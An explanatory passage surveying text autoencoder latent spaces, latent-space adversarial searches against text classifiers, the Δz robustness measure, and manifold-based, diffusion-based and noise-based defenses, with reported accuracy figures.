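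*TextLDM* (2026) uses a pretrained model during training, aligning the VAE's encoder with the internal features of Qwen3-1.7B. This improved generated text on all four datasets, even though every version of the VAE reconstructed its input almost perfectly. So VAEs can reconstruct text almost perfectly and still have very different latent spaces, as Shen and colleagues' theorem suggests. But better generated text doesn't prove that paraphrases have nearby codes.

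Carvalho and colleagues describe the codes of their language-model VAEs as more "semantically disentangled". In a disentangled space, different coordinates control different properties of the text. This could help a search that holds some coordinates fixed, but it doesn't ensure that short steps preserve meaning. If one coordinate controls negation, a short step along it may reverse the meaning and leave everything else unchanged.

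For a classifier with known labels, it may be enough to remove the label from the code. Zhao, Kim and colleagues did this in a version of the ARAE that changes a review's sentiment. They trained a classifier to predict the sentiment from the code, and trained the encoder to make that prediction fail. Two decoders, one for positive reviews and one for negative, then supplied the sentiment.

When the team encoded 1,000 reviews and decoded them with the decoder for the opposite sentiment, people judged that the sentiment had changed as intended in 74% of them. An adversarial search could instead keep the decoder for the original review's class and change only the code. Keeping the sentiment is probably easier than reversing it, but the decoder would still control it imperfectly. For example, when the team tried to reverse the positive review "great indoor mall", the result was "no smoking mall",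 which isn't clearly negative.

### How much can the codes tolerate?

Making codes more tolerant to noise leaves room for fewer of them. Suppose every sentence needs its own ball of radius r, and all the balls have to fit inside a larger ball of radius R. In d dimensions, the number of sentences can't exceed

(R/r)^d.

Doubling r reduces this limit by a factor of 4 in two dimensions and about 10³⁰ in 100 dimensions. But the limit in 100 dimensions is so high that there may still be plenty of room. If R is 10 and r is 1, the limit is 10¹⁰⁰, while a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows only 10⁴⁰ strings of ten words.

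This helps explain why Shao and colleagues use 128 coordinates when ten are enough to copy four tokens. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²⁰ sequences of four. For each to have its own ball, r could be at most about 1/110 of R with ten coordinates, but about 0.69 of R with 128. Most of the sequences are meaningless, and balls never pack perfectly, so these limits are rough.

Extra coordinates also have drawbacks. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, the language model did worse with 256 coordinates than with 128, although reconstruction remained accurate. They suggest that a larger code may store irrelevant details. *DiLaDiff* (2026) similarly found that larger latent spaces recovered more tokens, up to a point, but did not always improve the generated text.

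Pathak, Jain and Berg (2026), in *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders*, built a model that reproduced up to 97.4% of documents word for word. The documents had up to 1,024 tokens, and the most accurate version represented each one with 256 vectors of 896 numbers, or 229,376 numbers in total. Such accuracy would almost eliminate the reconstruction errors that distort a search's starting point. But in a code that large, a random step typically moves only about 1/480 of its own length in any given direction.

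Pathak and colleagues describe a fundamental tension between accurate reconstruction, short codes and a smooth latent space, but their own results are mixed. In one training stage, they added penalties, including a KL term that pulls each coordinate's average and spread towards those of a standard Gaussian. The share of documents reproduced exactly fell from 53.6% to 29.8% with the language model Gemma, but rose from 92.8% to 96.8% with Qwen. Adding a small network then raised Gemma's share to 70.6%. The KL term rescales the coordinates without adding noise, so these results don't measure how much noise the codes can tolerate.

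Training on meaning creates another conflict, because accurate reconstruction depends on wording as well as meaning. Suppose every meaning has eight equally common phrasings, and training gives all eight the same code. The code then doesn't identify the original phrasing, so the average reconstruction loss is at least ln 8, or about 2.1 nats, per sentence, and greedy decoding reproduces the original wording only one time in eight.

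That would also be a poor space for an adversarial search. Each code would produce only one phrasing, so the search couldn't test whether any of the other seven fools the classifier. The search needs paraphrases to have separate codes that are close together, with a larger gap before the meaning changes. SONAR's mix of losses is one attempt at this compromise.

### Which of these spaces have faced a search?

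Zhao, Dua and Singh searched the latent space of an ARAE, and SPARTA searches that of SONAR. The two attacks differ in their targets, search methods and training data, so comparing their results can't show how much SONAR's training on translations helped.

Shen and colleagues tested their denoising model on neighbors, generated text and edits such as changing the tense. Shao and colleagues evaluated their codes through language modeling, and Pathak and colleagues tested reconstruction and image captioning. None of these experiments included an adversarial search.

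A fairer comparison would run the same search against the same classifier in spaces that differ only in their training, such as those of the SONAR versions that Duquenne and colleagues trained with different mixtures of losses. People would then label all the decoded sentences. The version trained with plain autoencoding would start from the most accurate copies, but SONAR's final mixture might keep the meaning better as the search moved away. The labels would show which advantage matters more at the distances where searches stop.

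## What does the distance to the nearest latent adversary say about a classifier?

The distance at which a latent search stops depends on the classifier as well as on the latent space. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared classifiers by Δz, the distance between the latent vectors of the original input and the adversary found. They count a classifier as more robust if changing its output takes a longer move in latent space. The comparison needs no labeled data, because the search only checks whether the output changes.

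### Ranking five classifiers

The team ran the search on 1,260 test sentences for entailment and 100 images of handwritten digits. They also counted the inputs on which each classifier had the largest Δz.

| Task | Classifier | Test accuracy | Average Δz | Largest Δz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Embedding | 62.04% | 0.12 | 15% of inputs |
| Entailment | LSTM | 69.60% | 0.14 | 18% |
| Entailment | TreeLSTM | 89.04% | 0.26 | 66% |
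| Digits | Random forest | 90.45% | 1.24 | 22% |
| Digits | LeNet, a convolutional network | 98.71% | 1.61 | 78% |

In both tasks, the more accurate classifiers have the larger Δz. Zhao and colleagues found the same trend across 80 digit classifiers that differed in layer size, regularization and amount of training data. They conclude that the method can evaluate classifiers automatically without labels.

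The evidence for text is much weaker than for digits. With only three classifiers, a score unrelated to accuracy would still rank them correctly one time in six. The TreeLSTM classifier's lead is far too large to be chance, but the other two are hard to separate. The LSTM classifier had the largest Δz on about 227 sentences and the embedding classifier on about 189, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time.

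Δz also can't be converted into an accuracy. The random forest for digits and the TreeLSTM for text are almost equally accurate, but their distances are 1.24 and 0.26. The scale of the latent spaces doesn't explain this difference, since the digit search moved about 16% of a typical latent vector's length and the text search 2.6%. At best, Δz shows which of two classifiers is better at the same task when both are tested with the same generator.

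### A perfect classifier and an insensitive one

A search stops at the first change of output, whether the classifier has made a mistake or the correct label has changed. Suppose the premise is "A man is playing a guitar on stage", and a search moves along a line that passes through four hypotheses:

| Distance | Hypothesis | Correct label | Perfect classifier | Brittle classifier | Insensitive classifier |
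|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A man is playing an instrument. | entailment | entailment | entailment | entailment |
| 0.10 | A person is playing an instrument. | entailment | entailment | neutral | entailment |
| 0.30 | A man is playing the drums. | contradiction | contradiction | contradiction | entailment |
| 0.50 | A man is asleep. | contradiction | contradiction | contradiction | contradiction |

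The perfect classifier has a Δz of 0.30 because the correct label changes at that distance. The brittle classifier makes one mistake and has a Δz of 0.10, so it correctly ranks lower. The insensitive classifier also makes one mistake, but its Δz of 0.50 is the highest of the three. Δz therefore penalizes a classifier for changing its output unnecessarily but rewards it for missing a change in the correct label.

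A classifier that read only the premise would never change its output, so its Δz would be infinite. If each premise came with all three labels equally often, the classifier would be right only a third of the time.

A Δz of 0.26 is also hard to judge without knowing what a perfect classifier would score in the same space. People could estimate that score by taking the classifier's place in the search and stopping it at the first sentence whose correct label has changed. If their average were 0.28, many of the TreeLSTM classifier's label changes could be correct, but if it were 1.0, most would probably be errors. The published examples, such as "lost in a bed", suggest that at least some of the changes are correct.

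### Why does the distance follow accuracy?

One reason is that the search also starts from sentences the classifier gets wrong. At the accuracies above, the embedding classifier would misclassify about 478 of the 1,260 sentences and the TreeLSTM classifier about 138. Suppose both classifiers averaged a Δz of 0.05 on the sentences they got wrong and 0.25 on the rest. Their overall averages would be about 0.17 and 0.23, even though they are equally robust around the sentences they get right.

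In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) assume that real images lie on a data manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible pixel values. An adversarial example on this surface is an image that could occur naturally, so a classifier that gets it wrong has made an ordinary generalization error, the kind that a test set measures. This argument works only if the adversarial example has the same correct label as the original image, which their definition requires.

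The same reasoning applies to text. Suppose a classifier labels the original sentence correctly, nearby sentences have the same true label as the original, and the classifier errs on each of them independently at its test error rate. On average, the search would try 2.6 new sentences before finding an error by the embedding classifier, counting the one with the error, 3.3 for the LSTM classifier and 9.1 for the TreeLSTM classifier. The three classifiers rank in the same order by Δz. In reality, errors on similar sentences are not independent, and some labels change.

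To test the idea, Stutz and colleagues trained image classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 examples and attacked them in two ways. One attack changed the pixels directly. The other changed an image's latent vector by following the classifier's gradient through a decoder. They trained a separate decoder for each class so that the decoded image would keep its label, and they counted a latent attack only if the classifier had originally labeled the image correctly.

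The latent attack succeeded less often against classifiers with lower test error. This relationship was clear for letters and digits but weaker for pictures of clothing, where the generated images were less like real errors. The success rate of the pixel attack hardly depended on test error unless the classifier had trained on adversarial examples. Pixel attacks left the manifold at almost a right angle.

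If text behaves in the same way, Δz is largely an indirect measure of accuracy and may be a poor measure of robustness to typos or clumsy word swaps. But all the evidence comes from images, whose decoders change their output smoothly, whereas text decoders jump from one sentence to another. A generator for each class would also be harder to build for entailment, because it would need the premise as input, since the premise determines which hypotheses belong to the class.

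### Errors in the measurement

Comparing two classifiers through the same generator doesn't remove the effects of bad reconstructions, which can end a search almost as soon as it starts. An average distance of 0.12 could mean that most searches stopped near 0.12, or that 40% stopped almost immediately and the rest at 0.20. Publishing the full distribution of distances would help distinguish these cases.

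Random sampling can even reverse the ranking, because it overestimates the distance to the nearest adversary more for some classifiers than for others:

| Classifier | Where its output changes | Nearest adversary | Typical Δz found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Beyond one flat boundary | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| B | In 5% of directions, from 0.15 outwards | 0.15 | 0.15 |

These figures assume 100 dimensions and 100 samples per shell. Classifier A's nearest adversary is less than half as far away as B's, but random steps rarely reach it, so A appears more robust than B. This ranking may be acceptable for judging robustness to random variation in wording, but it would be misleading for an attacker who can choose the direction.

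### Sentences the decoder can't write

A search can test a classifier only on sentences that the decoder produces. Zhao and colleagues trained their decoder on short sentences, most of them about everyday scenes. If it never produced passive sentences, a classifier that failed on every passive sentence could still have a large Δz. A decoder that produced a narrower range of sentences would tend to make every classifier look more robust.

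Finding no adversary near the original doesn't show that a classifier is robust to paraphrase. If 100 independent samples at some distance include no adversary, we can be about 95% confident that adversaries make up less than 3% of what this decoder produces there. That limit doesn't apply to paraphrases written by people or other generators. SPARTA, for instance, failed on many queries where other attacks succeeded.

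The choice of generator can also affect which of two classifiers looks better. Suppose one classifier fails on passive sentences and another fails when "in" becomes "at". A generator that often changes prepositions but rarely produces passives would make the first look better, and one that does the opposite would make the second look better.

### Training on generated sentences

Adversarial examples can also serve as training data. Wang, Wang and colleagues added successful attacks from CAT-Gen, which rewrites a review for a different type of product, to the training data of a sentiment classifier. They did the same with two kinds of word swap, then tested each retrained classifier on 1,000 held-out attacks of every kind:

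| Tested on | Nothing added to training | Jin and colleagues' swaps added | Alzantot and colleagues' swaps added | CAT-Gen added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reviews | 91.9% | 92.7% | 92.2% | 92.4% |
| Jin and colleagues' swaps | 84.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% | 84.4% |
| Alzantot and colleagues' swaps | 82.9% | 88.6% | 94.6% | 83.4% |
| CAT-Gen | 49.3% | 52.7% | 51.2% | 92.5% |

Training a classifier on CAT-Gen's reviews raised its accuracy against CAT-Gen's attacks by 43 percentage points but had almost no effect on its accuracy against word swaps. Training on word swaps helped only slightly against CAT-Gen. Different attacks find different weaknesses, so fixing those found by one generator may leave the others in place.

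The gain of 43 points may also overstate the improvement. The held-out set contains only attacks that fooled the original classifier. With two possible labels, a classifier could score well by learning to recognize CAT-Gen's style and giving the opposite of the original classifier's answer. Testing on CAT-Gen reviews that failed to fool the original classifier would reveal this. And if some rewrites changed the sentiment, the retrained classifier would have learned the wrong labels, and the test would have counted them as correct.

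Stutz and colleagues also trained image classifiers on latent adversaries, which substantially improved ordinary accuracy when they knew the true manifold, especially with few training images. The benefit shrank as the manifold became harder for their generators to approximate, a discouraging sign for text. Adding more adversarial examples may not help much either. In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), the gains from adding them to a set of film reviews leveled off once the set was four to five times its original size.

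### Moving inputs back to the manifold

A defense can also use a generator when the classifier is running. Nguyen and Luu (2022), in *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, train a GAN to imitate the embeddings, or vectors, that a language model such as BERT computes for ordinary texts. The defense then handles each new text in four steps:

1. Compute the text's embedding t.
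2. Use a small network to choose which cluster of embeddings t belongs to.
3. Draw several random noise vectors and generate an embedding in that cluster from each.
4. Pass the generated embedding closest to t to the classifier in place of t.

The clusters matter because a GAN that starts from ordinary Gaussian noise produces one connected set of outputs, while text embeddings seem to form separate groups. When Nguyen and Luu removed the clusters, BERT's accuracy on film reviews under one attack fell from 33.7% to 4.3%. Generating an embedding closer to t didn't always help, and drawing too many noise vectors slightly reduced robustness, perhaps because some of the closest matches came from improbable parts of the latent space.

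These are BERT's accuracies without and with the defense, under three attacks that replace words:

| Texts | No attack | PWWS | Jin and colleagues | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (AG News) | 94.4% → 94.3% | 39.2% → 70.0% | 27.9% → 50.0% | 39.0% → 55.2% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 92.2% → 92.2% | 6.5% → 38.7% | 2.3% → 44.2% | 1.0% → 33.7% |
| Yelp reviews | 95.3% → 95.2% | 13.7% → 36.8% | 10.5% → 40.9% | 2.8% → 28.6% |

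The defense barely lowers the classifier's accuracy on ordinary text, but it makes the classifier slower. It beat the other defenses in most comparisons. Against BERT-Attack on Yelp reviews, however, another method did better, keeping BERT's accuracy at 43.8%.

Nguyen and Luu also found that adversarial film reviews had embeddings further from the learned manifold than ordinary reviews did. Random synonym swaps left this distance almost unchanged, so replacing words doesn't explain the difference. But an attack usually stops as soon as the label changes, just past the classifier's boundary. If the boundary runs between clusters, any text that ends up there will be far from both clusters, however natural it sounds.

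Nguyen and Luu didn't test the defense against a latent search, and it may be much weaker there. A fluent latent adversary could have an embedding that is already close to the manifold. Replacing it with a nearby generated embedding would then change little, and the classifier would make the same mistake. *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) looks for texts off the manifold, and detectors of this kind could miss such sentences for the same reason.

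Some of the gains could also come from randomness. If the defense draws new noise vectors for every query, the classifier's scores vary even when the text doesn't, which misleads attacks that choose words by small differences in score. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes a defense that relies on this effect alone, adding noise to a model's hidden layers without extra training. In Wang, Xiao and colleagues' tests on short film reviews, this defense raised BERT's accuracy under Jin and colleagues' attack from 6.3% to 11.6%. Averaging the scores from repeated queries would show how much of a defense's protection depends on noise.

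### Newer defenses

*DiffuseDef* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) cleans a text's internal representation with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise step by step. The defense makes ten noisy copies of the representation, cleans each in five steps and gives the classifier their average. On AG News, BERT with this defense was 84.5% accurate under Jin and colleagues' attack, compared with 10.2% for ordinary BERT and 54.7% for the adversarially trained model the defense was built on.

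We can't compare that 84.5% directly with Nguyen and Luu's 50.0%, because ordinary BERT scored 27.9% in their experiment and 10.2% in this one, although both teams followed the same published attack rules. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) recommends DiffuseDef as the main defense for testing new diffusion-based attacks on text. Li, Zhou and colleagues warn that removing noise can change a text's meaning, and they average several copies partly to limit this.

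Wang, Xiao and colleagues defend classifiers without a generator. They remove from each text the direction in which its word vectors vary most, on the theory that attacks exploit a few dominant directions. On short film reviews, this raised BERT's accuracy under Jin and colleagues' attack from 6.3% to 30.4%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 92.1% to 90.9%. It helped the newer language model Qwen2.5 much less, raising accuracy under the same attack from 5.7% to 9.1%. Removing five directions raised Qwen2.5's accuracy under attack to 13.7%, but its ordinary accuracy dropped from 93.5% to 87.6%.
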